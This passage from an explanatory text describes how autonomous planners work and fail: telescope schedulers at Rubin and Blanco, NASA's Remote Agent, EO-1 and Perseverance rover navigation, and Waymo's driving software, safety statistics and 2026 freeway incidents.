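The scheduler compares possible next steps rather than alternative plans for the whole night. Its long-term behaviour therefore depends on the weights, tiers and prepared sequences, which people tune by simulating the survey. The simulator runs the same scheduling code with models of the weather, the sky's brightness and the telescope's movements. Since 2018, the team has produced over 1,000 simulated surveys, and astronomers have measured how well each would serve their research.

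A committee of scientists reviews the results and recommends a strategy to the observatory's director. A week before the survey began, *Survey Cadence Optimization Committee's Survey Start Recommendations* (Bianco, 2026) set out the committee's latest adjustments, which took account of what the team had learned about the telescope's real performance. AlphaZero also improved through many trials, but an algorithm turned the results into new weights. At Rubin, people use the results to adjust the strategy, partly because the survey has no single goal equivalent to checkmate. A schedule that is good for finding asteroids may be worse for studying distant galaxies, and somebody has to decide between them.

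The simulations were fairly accurate. When Jones and colleagues re-simulated only the periods in 2025 when a trial survey was running, the simulated number of visits was within about 10% of the real number. The scheduler chose over 20,000 science images between May and September that year, and almost 50,000 more during the early operations that followed.

Most of the faults that Jones and colleagues describe arose in the settings or in the software connecting the scheduler to the telescope. In one early test, the telescope suddenly swung to an unrelated field, and staff spent several hours tracing the move to a filter omitted from a configuration file. In another test, a limit on how often the camera could change filters blocked some of the requested images, and experts raised the limit the same night.

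A gravitational-wave alert revealed a gap in the strategy. The area of sky that might contain the source was larger than the designers had anticipated. The scheduler followed its prepared sequence, and parts of the area set below the horizon before the telescope returned to photograph them in other filters. The team later added code that divides such areas into smaller pieces for the telescope to observe in order.

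### Learning from old schedules

The scheduler that ran the Blanco telescope in June 2026 learned how to choose observations from records, so nobody had to choose weights for it. Hur, Drlica-Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *From Historical Schedules to On-Sky Control*, used behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning in which a network learns to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. The expert was obstac, a program that specialists had designed for the Dark Energy Survey, a six-year project on the same telescope.

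The researchers had suitable records from 689 nights. They trained the network on 553 of them, containing 63,824 decisions, and set aside the rest for choosing the best version and for testing. At each decision, the network takes in the positions of the telescope, Sun and Moon, the predicted brightness of the sky, recent blurring by the atmosphere and the survey's progress. It can choose among 6,080 patches of sky and five colour filters, or 30,400 actions in all. A mask removes those with nothing left to observe, and the network gives each remaining action *a* in situation *s* a probability π(a | s). Training minimises the average of

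−log π(a* | s)

where *a\** is the action that obstac took. The loss is small when the network gives that action a high probability. Training took about half an hour on one graphics processor.

To judge the results, Hur and colleagues used a measure of image quality called the effective exposure time factor:

t_eff = η² × (0.9 / blur)² × (dark-sky brightness / actual brightness)

Here η² accounts for light lost in the atmosphere, and the blur is the apparent width of a star in arcseconds. On a clear, dark night with a blur of 1.2 arcseconds, t_eff is (0.9 / 1.2)², or about 0.56. A 100-second exposure is then equivalent to about 56 seconds under the reference conditions.

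The network chose the same filter as obstac in 61.4% of situations from the test nights and the same patch of sky in 24.3%. These figures understate the network's performance, because obstac often had several equally good options. The network's choice was within five degrees of obstac's in 81.3% of cases, and the average t_eff was identical, at 0.672. The main difference was how far the telescope moved, with an average slew of 4.72 degrees for obstac and 1.65 degrees for the network.

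### How small errors compound

In that test, the network made each choice in a situation that obstac had created. Hur and colleagues next simulated whole nights in which the network's own choices determined the situations that followed. Its average t_eff was 6.9 ± 3.4% below obstac's. There was no clear difference at the start of the night, but the gap grew to about 13% by the end.

This pattern is typical of compounding error, a well-known weakness of imitation learning. A small mistake puts the system in a situation slightly different from those in its training data, where it's more likely to make another. Suppose a scheduler makes a poor choice 1% of the time in familiar situations. Over a night of 100 exposures, it will make one poor choice on average if it always recovers at once, but about 37 if every choice after the first poor one is also poor.

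The Blanco network had a milder problem, probably caused by its tendency to choose short slews. As the Earth turns, a region of sky that was high in the evening sinks towards the western horizon, where its light passes through more air. Obstac would move to a better region in time, but the network tended to stay nearby. By the end of the night, the network's targets were on average behind about 9% more air than obstac's.

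Preliminary checks suggest that the way the network picked actions made this worse. Suppose obstac makes a long slew 30% of the time in some situation, spread evenly over 30 distant patches. A network that has learned this perfectly gives each one a probability of 1%. If a nearby patch has a probability of 20%, a scheduler that always takes the most probable action will never make a long slew in that situation. Hur and colleagues found that the network's probabilities, taken together, implied roughly as many long slews as obstac made, but that it chose far fewer.

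Even so, the network did much better than simple rules. It accumulated about 50% more effective exposure than choosing at random and covered the survey area far more evenly than always moving to the nearest unfinished field. Its total exposure was similar to obstac's, but less evenly spread.

### Half a night at Blanco

On 24 June 2026, the network controlled the real telescope for 5.2 hours and took 149 exposures, with an average t_eff of 0.75 (standard deviation 0.26). Hur and colleagues describe this as the first time a learned scheduler has run a leading national observatory's telescope in real time. Their later simulation of the same half-night also averaged 0.75 and included 92% of the same field and filter combinations.

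The close match is good evidence that the simulator was accurate for that night. It is much weaker evidence of how the scheduler compares with obstac, because obstac could not use the telescope at the same time. The average of 0.75 is higher than the 0.672 from the archive test, but the weather was unusually good for the season, and good weather raises t_eff whichever scheduler chooses the targets.

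The 149 exposures were also not 149 independent tests, since they were all taken under the same sky within a few hours. The test included no thick cloud and covered only one season. Errors also had less time to build up in a half-night than in the full nights on which the gap reached 13%. Measuring the scheduler's robustness would take many more nights, including some with poor conditions.

### Schedulers that learn by trial and error

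Hur and colleagues plan to use reinforcement learning next. They would start from the recorded nights and add simulated variations in which the scheduler makes different choices. This would train the scheduler to recover from situations caused by its own decisions, which should reduce the drift.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMR*, have trained such a scheduler for radio telescopes, so far only in simulation. Its network receives the available targets as a map of the sky. The reward increases with observing time and decreases with time spent moving the telescope or changing instruments. The reward also includes a penalty for turning too far in one direction, because the telescope then has to stop and unwind its cables.

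Over simulated 24-hour periods, the learned scheduler spent 86% of the time observing, compared with 78% for a carefully tuned rule that looked a short way ahead. Over two hours, the difference was only one percentage point. The learned scheduler's advantage in long sessions seems to come from accepting small delays to avoid large ones. It changed instruments more often than the rule did, losing about 1.8 minutes each time, but had to unwind the cables less often.

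The simulated telescope moved in a simplified way, and the researchers set the penalties by hand. The scheduler was especially sensitive to the cable penalty. If the penalty was too high, the scheduler became overcautious and stuck to nearby targets, and if it was too low, the scheduler went back to short-sighted choices. Huang and colleagues expect each observatory would have to tune the penalties for itself.

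In June 2026, Alex Zhang, Jackson Craig and Lara Waldrop published a reinforcement learning scheduler for NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory, a spacecraft that studies the outermost part of the Earth's atmosphere. Hur and colleagues list the scheduler among methods that use simulated training environments, and do not mention it being used to operate the spacecraft.

### The decisions left to people

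People, not these schedulers, decide which scientific goals to pursue. For Hubble, a committee of astronomers reviewed the proposals and the institute's director chose among them. Rubin's goals come from years of negotiation between research groups. The Blanco network learned the Dark Energy Survey's priorities by copying obstac, and would keep following them even if astronomers' interests changed.

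People also define what counts as a good schedule. The t_eff factor measures the quality of individual images, but Hur and colleagues point out that uniform coverage and a balance of filters also matter. A scheduler trained only to maximise t_eff could produce excellent images of the wrong mixture of fields.

People also provide most of the model of the environment. Engineers and astronomers supplied Hubble's orbital constraints and Rubin's predictions of slewing times and sky brightness. The Blanco network learned a policy directly from data, but one of its inputs is sky brightness predicted by a separate, hand-built model.

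These schedulers hardly ever explore deliberately. Jones and colleagues think that further testing might allow Rubin to observe closer to the Moon than 30 degrees. Rubin could lose half an hour if the test trips the camera's voltage supply, but success would open up more of the sky for the rest of the survey. The delivery robot faced a similar choice about the unfamiliar corridor, with a smaller possible loss. Rubin's scheduler cannot consider the test because the mask removes those pointings before the scheduler compares options, so engineers will have to decide whether to run it. The Blanco network had more freedom to explore, but it always took the action it rated most probable. Its weights also stayed fixed through the night, so it could respond to a change in the atmosphere but could not learn that staying with a sinking target was a mistake.

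## Spacecraft and Mars rovers that plan for themselves

Observatory staff can step in quickly when a scheduler makes a mistake, but a spacecraft may be out of contact for hours or days, and a radio signal takes 12.5 minutes on average to reach Mars. Controllers have therefore traditionally written out the commands in advance, as Hubble's did. This works as long as nothing unexpected happens. In 1999, NASA first tried sending a spacecraft goals instead and letting its software work out the commands.

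### Remote Agent's four parts

In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe built to test new technology. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, in *Remote Agent Experiment*, give an example of the instructions it could accept: photograph certain asteroids over the next week and run the engine 90% of the time. Four parts of the program shared the work:

- The mission manager selected the goals for the next stretch of the flight and combined them with a forecast of the craft's state at the start of it.
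- The planner searched for a set of activities that would achieve those goals within constraints written by engineers, such as pointing the camera at an asteroid before photographing it. At a dead end, it undid its latest choice and tried another.
- The executive broke each activity down into commands, sent them and monitored the results.
- Livingstone, the diagnosis program, received a copy of every command along with simplified sensor readings, and inferred the state of each component.

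If something failed, the executive tried another method or requested a repair from Livingstone. If that didn't work, it abandoned the plan, put the craft into a safe state and requested a new plan.

Livingstone had a model of how each component behaves when it is working and when it is broken. It looked for combinations of working and broken parts that were consistent with the commands and the sensor readings. Suppose the executive turns on a heater, but the sensor on the heater's switch still reads "off". Either the switch is stuck or the sensor is broken. If the temperature is rising, the sensor must be broken, and the plan can continue.

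The team tested Remote Agent with four simulated faults that looked real to the program. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), an announcement from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes how it responded to them.

| Simulated fault | Remote Agent's response |
|---|---|
| Camera stuck on | Made a new plan that allowed for the camera's power use |
| Electronics unit not working | Reactivated the unit |
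| Sensor failure | Identified the sensor as faulty, not the device it measured |
| Thruster stuck off | Switched to a different set of thrusters |

The camera fault tested the whole loop. The first plan included switching the camera off. When this proved impossible, the plan failed and the planner produced another that left the camera on.

### The deadlock

The experiment began on the morning of 17 May. According to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, the planner's search soon began to differ from what the team had seen in ground tests. This happened because the spacecraft's file of asteroid targets differed from the copy on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. It still found a correct plan.

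Early the next morning, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine when it should have. Two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. This deadlock had never occurred in about 3,000 runs on the ground.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* how such an error arises. A thread checks whether anything new has happened, finds nothing and goes to sleep until the next signal. If a signal arrives after the check but before the thread is asleep, the thread misses it and may never wake up. The solution is to prevent any interruption between the check and the sleep.

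In 1997, Havelund and colleagues had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive. They used a model checker, which goes through every order in which the threads of a simplified program can act. Ordinary testing covers only the orders that happen to occur.

In its announcement, JPL credited Remote Agent with helping to diagnose its own bug. The program seems to have helped mainly by sending messages to Earth, which showed that it was still running but had stopped following the plan. Engineers then found the error in the code. Livingstone could not diagnose a fault in the executive because its models described only the spacecraft's hardware.

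The team stopped the run with about 70% of its objectives achieved, then wrote and tested a new six-hour scenario in about ten hours. The mission's managers approved the scenario but not a fix for the bug, because they thought the fix had not been tested enough. During the second run, on 21 May, a lost message left Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the ion engine's state. The error did not affect the rest of the run, and the experiment met all its objectives.

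Remote Agent planned, acted, diagnosed faults and replanned without a person between these steps, but only for 29 hours in the first run and six in the second. It handled all four faults the team had prepared. The two real problems were in the software and its communications, which Remote Agent's models did not cover.

### A second look at Mount Erebus

The Autonomous Sciencecraft software began running on the Earth Observing-1 satellite as an experiment in 2003 and became the satellite's main operations software in November 2004. It analysed images on board and changed the observing plan in response. According to JPL, the satellite was retired in spring 2017.

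*Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006) gives the timings for one response on 7 May 2004.

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:40 | The satellite photographs Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica |
| 14:18–14:47 | The software detects increased heat in the image |
| 14:47–15:03 | The planner schedules another image of Erebus and drops one of Stromboli, a volcano in Italy |
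| 15:58 | The satellite reports the detection at its first contact with the ground |
| 20:10 | The satellite photographs Erebus again |

The second image came six and a half hours after the first. Under the earlier procedure, people would have needed 7 to 14 days to download and process the first image and another 5 to 12 days to plan the second.

The planner, CASPER, repaired its existing schedule instead of building a new one, much as Hubble's scheduler did. This allowed it to manage more than 5,000 activities a week on very little computing power. It could also try to fix a problem that did not exist. For example, if an instrument scheduled to turn on at 10:00 came on a minute early, CASPER would count both the power it was already using and the power it was expected to use until 10:00. CASPER might then predict a shortage and delete later observations to prevent it.

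Chien and colleagues report that the software increased the scientific return per megabyte a hundredfold, because the satellite could send, for example, the outline of a flood instead of the whole image. The figure applies to the kinds of event that scientists had set the software to look for, so it does not mean a hundred times as many discoveries. The software also cut operating costs by more than $1 million a year, which helped get the mission extended. SpaceNews reported that costs fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million a year.

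Over the whole mission, the software ran 1,470 of these scientific scenarios and detected an event in 257 of them, or about 17%. Scientists set the priorities that determined how the software responded. Some of the detectors were support vector machines, which learn from labelled examples to tell one class of image from another.

### How Perseverance chooses a path

The Perseverance rover has been on Mars since February 2021. Engineers plan each day's activities, but the rover must handle obstacles itself while driving. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) describes the rover's navigation software, ENav, which looks up to 15 metres ahead.

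ENav first turns pairs of camera images into a map of the ground's height. It then considers a fixed, branching set of hundreds of possible paths made up of arcs and turns. According to JPL, each path has a basic penalty score, which includes its driving time and the distance that would remain between its end and the goal. A slower, more thorough program checks only the most promising paths for safety.

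Suppose ENav gives the path straight ahead an estimated score of 40, a curve to the left 46 and a curve to the right 58, where lower is better. The safety check rejects the straight path because it would take one wheel over a rock that is too high. The left-hand path passes, so the rover takes it without checking the right-hand one. Alpha-beta search in chess also saves work by skipping options, but only those that provably cannot change the result. ENav instead relies on its estimated scores to put the best paths first.

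The check covers each wheel separately, so the rover can pass between obstacles that would have stopped earlier rovers. People can also mark areas that the rover must stay inside or avoid.

While driving, the rover compares successive images to measure how far it has really moved, since its wheels may be slipping. Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* (2026) that this has worked 99.83% of the time. In late 2024, the rover reached ground so featureless that the method failed 34 times in 75 metres, stopping two drives. For the next drive, engineers relaxed the safety rule to require only one successful measurement every 20 metres. The ground was firm, and they knew the rover could free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward.

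### Three-quarters or nine-tenths

NASA often says that about 90% of Perseverance's driving is autonomous. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) compares this with about 6.2% for Curiosity, which landed in 2012.

Maimone and colleagues also use the 90% figure, but they give a more precise breakdown of the distance driven up to 11 December 2025. The rover drove 75% of that distance in the mode where it steers around obstacles itself, and another 23% along a path sent from Earth.

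The higher figure probably includes stretches where the software analysed the ground but people had chosen the path. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) says that the navigation system was used to "evaluate" 88% of the first 17.7 kilometres. Three-quarters is therefore the better estimate of how far the rover has steered itself. That is still a large advance, since the earlier Opportunity rover evaluated only 2.4 kilometres in this way in 14 years.

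Perseverance's longest one-day drive, in June 2025, covered 411.7 metres, and the rover steered itself for 403 of them. A year later it passed the marathon distance of 42.195 kilometres, after five years and four months on Mars. Opportunity took 11 years and two months to drive that far, according to JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026). Better navigation explains only part of the difference, because Perseverance's mission also called for long drives between sampling sites.

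### Picking rocks and rearranging the day

When Perseverance arrives somewhere new, its AEGIS software can choose a rock to study before the images reach scientists on Earth. AEGIS finds rocks in a wide-angle image, ranks them by features that scientists have specified, such as size, shape and brightness, and points the SuperCam instrument at the best match. SuperCam can fire a laser at the rock and analyse the resulting light to determine the rock's composition. AEGIS may pass over a rock that is unusual in a way the scientists did not specify.

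The rover also has an onboard planner, which mostly does scheduling. Engineers can't predict exactly how long a drive will take, so they have to allow extra time. With a fixed timetable, the rover would waste any extra time it didn't need, but the onboard planner can move activities as the day goes on.

If engineers allow two hours for a drive and it takes 80 minutes, the planner could start the next observation 40 minutes early and let the rover sleep sooner, which would save energy. If enough energy was left, it could add a lower-priority observation. People still supply the list of observations, the priorities and the limits on power and temperature.

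### Waypoints from a language model

ENav needs a destination, so people normally study images of the terrain and provide a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For two drives in December 2025, JPL gave this job to Anthropic's Claude, a language model that can also interpret images. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how the model used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a route with waypoints.

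Before sending the resulting commands, engineers ran them through a detailed simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also made minor edits to the plan, according to a summary by Particle.news. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, using its own navigation system to handle obstacles.

The drives showed that a language model can plan a usable route, but not how often it would plan a dangerous one. The model ran only on Earth, where engineers had time to check its routes and could have caught a bad one before sending it. The rover could also have avoided some hazards that the model missed.

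The main benefit would probably be saving people's time. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 members of the rover's robotic operations team left between September 2024 and December 2025, and that the mission could replace only 40% of them because of budget cuts.

### Learning from Mars, on Earth

Perseverance's driving has improved since it landed, but mainly because engineers have studied the results and changed its software and settings. At first, ENav could not plan routes on slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit engineers had based on how a test version of Curiosity performed in pure sand. For two months in 2024, steeper slopes and denser rocks prevented any autonomous driving.

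Engineers then used simulations to find which limits they could safely relax. Some changes needed only new settings, while others needed new software, which the rover began using in August 2025. The rover had already attempted slopes of more than 20 degrees under autonomous navigation in late 2024, while climbing out of Jezero Crater, but it had not learned from experience that it could climb them.

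People also did the exploring when Perseverance lost its grip on a hill on the way out of Jezero Crater. The slope had looked easy, but the ground was unusually loose, and many drives stopped because the wheels slipped too much. The rover measured how much it slipped in each attempt, and engineers decided what to try next. They tried driving it across the slope, backwards, and both at once. They also directed it towards the northern side, where visible rocks suggested firmer ground, and it eventually reached the top.

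### Why missions were slow to adopt autonomy

Remote Agent met all its objectives in 1999, yet the Curiosity rover, which landed 13 years later, has done most of its driving under human direction. One reason is that mistakes are expensive. The Earth Observing-1 satellite cost more than $100 million, and its Sciencecraft software saved more than $1 million a year in operating costs, or $2 million based on figures from SpaceNews. If the software had added a 2% chance each year of losing a satellite worth $100 million, the expected loss of $2 million a year would have cancelled out even the larger saving. This calculation leaves out the software's scientific benefits and the years it could have taken to build a replacement. The Sciencecraft team could take more risk than most because the satellite had already finished its main mission.

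It is also hard to show that the added risk is small. If every run of Remote Agent had been equally likely to deadlock, 3,000 successful runs would have shown with 95% confidence that the chance of a deadlock per run was below about one in 1,000. But the deadlock occurred on the first flight, probably because the timing of events on the spacecraft differed from that in the tests. The team could also run only ten tests in four weeks on one of its most accurate test systems.

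Corrections created a similar problem, because each one could introduce new errors and required more testing. As the flight approached, the review board rejected six of the last ten proposed changes. Engineers preferred to avoid situations that might trigger a known bug rather than fix it. Bernard and colleagues found that the spacecraft's operators were least comfortable with the planner, whose exact commands they could not know in advance.

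Perseverance's managers have been cautious too, because they want the rover to be working when a future mission comes to collect its samples. Its team has installed a small software correction about every 30 months on average, compared with every nine months during Curiosity's first decade. Testing of the 2025 navigation software fell behind because engineers had removed motors from the test rover on Earth for another project. They installed the software on Perseverance anyway, but left some new features switched off until they could finish testing them.

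Limited computing power has been another obstacle, because processors that can withstand radiation are much slower than ordinary ones. Deep Space 1's processor ran at 20 megahertz, and Remote Agent could use at most 45% of its capacity. Perseverance has a second processor and a special chip to speed up image analysis. It also carries a commercial processor, originally for communicating with the Ingenuity helicopter. This processor is more than 20 times as fast as the rover's main computers but has no protection against radiation.

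Engineers wanted to use the commercial processor to work out the rover's position by matching the rover's camera images to a map made from orbit. An accurate position would allow longer drives without help from Earth. But the engineers found at least 46 faulty bits in the processor's memory, each of which could randomly change from 1 to 0. They wrote software to avoid the faulty areas and repeat the calculation until two results agreed to within about 10 centimetres. On 2 February 2026, the first attempt failed because of a memory error, but the next two gave identical answers and the rover updated its position.

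## Driverless cars

A driverless car in city traffic has to plan around people who keep moving and who react to what it does, whereas the Perseverance rover can stop whenever its software can't determine whether the ground is safe, because the rocks around it don't move. The largest driverless taxi service in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its taxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. They are Level 4 on the industry's automation scale, which means they do all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would do so under all conditions, but none exists.

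### From sensors to steering

Each Waymo car has cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Cameras can read signs and traffic lights, lidar gives precise shapes and distances, and radar tracks speeds even through heavy rain or fog. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the software turns this data into a path. The car repeats the cycle several times a second:

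- Perception: a neural network combines the data from all the sensors over time and identifies the objects around the car.
- Prediction: a second network, the "world decoder", estimates what other road users will do next.
- Generation: the same network proposes paths for the car.
- Validation: a separate program checks each proposed path against the limits of physics and traffic law, and can block it.
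- Control: the car steers, accelerates and brakes to follow the path until a newer one replaces it.

The software also has a detailed map of the streets. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares the map to a memory. Because the map already shows where the lanes and junctions are, the software can use its computing power for what is new, such as a temporary stop sign.

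A slower network, a vision-language model that takes in images and text, handles scenes that need interpretation. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini. If a vehicle is burning ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the faster networks might detect no obstacle, while the vision-language model can recommend turning around. It is too slow to control the car and estimates distances poorly, so it only supplies hints.

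### Passing a parked van

Neither of Waymo's overviews gives a formula for choosing between paths, so the scores in this example are made up. Suppose a van has stopped in a driverless car's lane. The only way past is through the oncoming lane, where another car is approaching. The software predicts a 70% chance that the other car will turn off before it reaches the van. Lower scores are better, and one point is about as bad as one second of delay.

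| | Other car turns off (70%) | Other car continues (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass now | 2 | 30 | 10.4 |
| Wait | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The 30 is the penalty for braking hard and dropping back behind the van. The driverless car waits. Half a second later the other car starts to indicate, and the predicted chance of a turn rises to 90%. Passing now scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8, so the driverless car pulls out.

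Averaging is reasonable here because both outcomes are safe. If one of them were a collision, choosing by weighted average could mean taking a small chance of injury to save a few seconds. The validation program can prevent this by rejecting the path outright, much as the Rubin scheduler's masks rule out parts of the sky before scoring.

The hardest part is predicting what other drivers will do, because they may react to the car itself, for example by slowing down when it edges out. A car that planned for the worst possible response from every driver, as a chess engine does with its opponent, would never pull out, so it needs realistic estimates of how people behave.

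### Training in simulation

As Stockfish's developers did with Leela's evaluations, Waymo trains small networks to imitate large "teacher" networks, which cannot run fast enough in a car.

Driverless cars do much of their practice in simulation. Replaying a recorded drive is of limited use because the recorded traffic will not react if the car brakes earlier than it originally did, so Waymo's simulator makes the other road users respond. A separate model, the Critic, evaluates the driving, and reinforcement learning adjusts the driving network to improve those evaluations.

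Waymo (2026) has also adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes, to produce artificial camera and lidar data. Engineers can use it to rerun a real drive with a different decision, or to create events the fleet has almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

This kind of practice helps only if the simulated world resembles the real one. Raquel Urtasun, who heads the rival company Waabi, argues in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) that developers should have to prove that their simulators are realistic. She says Waabi's simulator is 99.7% realistic, based on how closely a vehicle's driving in simulation matches its driving on the road, while Waymo cites internal benchmarks.

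Developers also disagree about how much structure to build into their systems. Some of Waymo's competitors rely on a single "end-to-end" network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands, which might let newer companies catch up faster. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, objects in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo also trains its networks end to end, but they produce explicit lists of objects and lanes along the way that the validation program can check.

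### From the desert to paying passengers

The modern history of driverless cars begins with a race that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. The best car covered about seven miles of the roughly 140-mile course. The later dates for Waymo come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund.

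| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 2004 | No car finishes the desert race |
| 2005 | Five cars finish a second desert race |
| 2007 | Cars complete a DARPA course on mock city streets, with traffic |
| 2009 | Google starts the project that becomes Waymo |
| 2020 | Waymo opens a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix |
| 2022 | Service expands to San Francisco |
| 2023 | Service expands to Los Angeles |
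| 2024 | Limited service begins in Austin |

The first public service therefore came 15 years after the first successful demonstration. One reason for the delay is that a demonstration on a short course, such as the 132-mile desert course of 2005, reveals almost nothing about rare accidents. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles, according to Waymo's safety data. A new driverless car would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers.

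Growth after 2020 was uneven too. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* projected a million by early 2026 if the pace continued. In November 2026, Fortune reported more than half a million rides a week.

### How the safety comparison works

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They also had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers.

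The human figure starts from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most, since busy districts tend to have more crashes. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the main finding does not depend on it.

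The improvement varies by type of crash. The cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. For front-to-rear collisions, the numbers were 88 and 169. The smaller gap is unsurprising, because careful driving does little to stop another driver from hitting the car from behind.

IIHS independently reached a similar result, using data from about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies running driverless cars had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.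 The main weaknesses are that the researchers relied on their own judgement and that only 64 driverless crashes met the standard.

Some critics accept Waymo's safety figures but object to comparing its cars with the average human driver. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that this standard is too low because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo has not calculated a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But it cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than even recent car models with human drivers.

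The fact that an empty taxi has nobody inside to injure probably explains little of the difference, because crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and a Waymo's airbags deploy even when it is empty.

Other gaps in the evidence are harder to close. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, although driving late at night is more dangerous. It also has too few miles to compare deaths separately. Analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The comparison also leaves out freeways, which is the most important gap for the events of November 2026.

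### The closed freeway lanes

The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove past warning signs into freeway construction zones near Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between the cones that marked closed lanes. Waymo paused freeway service in several cities that month and issued a recall in June. A recall of driverless cars is a formal notice of a safety defect, which the company usually corrects by changing the software.

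The problem returned after the freeway service resumed. Cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to keep cars away from such lanes. Three days later, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

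On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". To return, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company then suspended freeway driving nationwide but kept operating on ordinary streets.

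On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no permanent remedy as of 30 November. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already updated the software for it. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

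Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. They would therefore not appear in crash statistics, even if the comparison included freeways. The cars can have a much lower injury rate than human drivers and still make mistakes that most drivers would not.

### What rare situations demand of a planner

A closed lane contradicts the map. Suppose that only one freeway lane in 1,000 is closed, and that the cameras detect a line of cones at 90% of closed lanes and, because of cones left on the shoulder, at 1% of open ones. When the car detects cones, the chance that its lane is closed is

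0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%

The planner should move the car out of its lane even though the lane is probably open. If driving into a construction zone has a penalty of 1,000 and an unnecessary lane change a penalty of 5, a roughly 8% chance of construction gives staying an expected penalty of 83, compared with at most 5 for changing lanes.

Planning can still fail if the penalties are wrong. If a lorry alongside raises the penalty for changing lanes to 100, the car will stay in its lane and enter the construction zone. Something like this may have happened in the spring. According to the federal report on the June recall, the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The car cannot simply stop either, because stopping on a freeway is itself dangerous.

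The other incidents called for different abilities. A car that an officer has signalled to wait has to remember the instruction when a van hides the officer. On Interstate 280, the car had to work out why the police were driving slowly. The software may have treated the patrol cars as ordinary slow traffic, which is usually sensible to overtake. The validation program can enforce a rule against passing a police blockade only if another part of the system has recognised the blockade.

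### The people behind the cars

A Waymo car can contact a remote worker when it encounters a confusing situation. Waymo says that these workers provide information to help the car interpret the scene, and that an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. Its safety data does not include how often the cars request help, so it is difficult to judge how much they rely on people. Remote help also depends on the car detecting that it needs help, so it may not send a request if it mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

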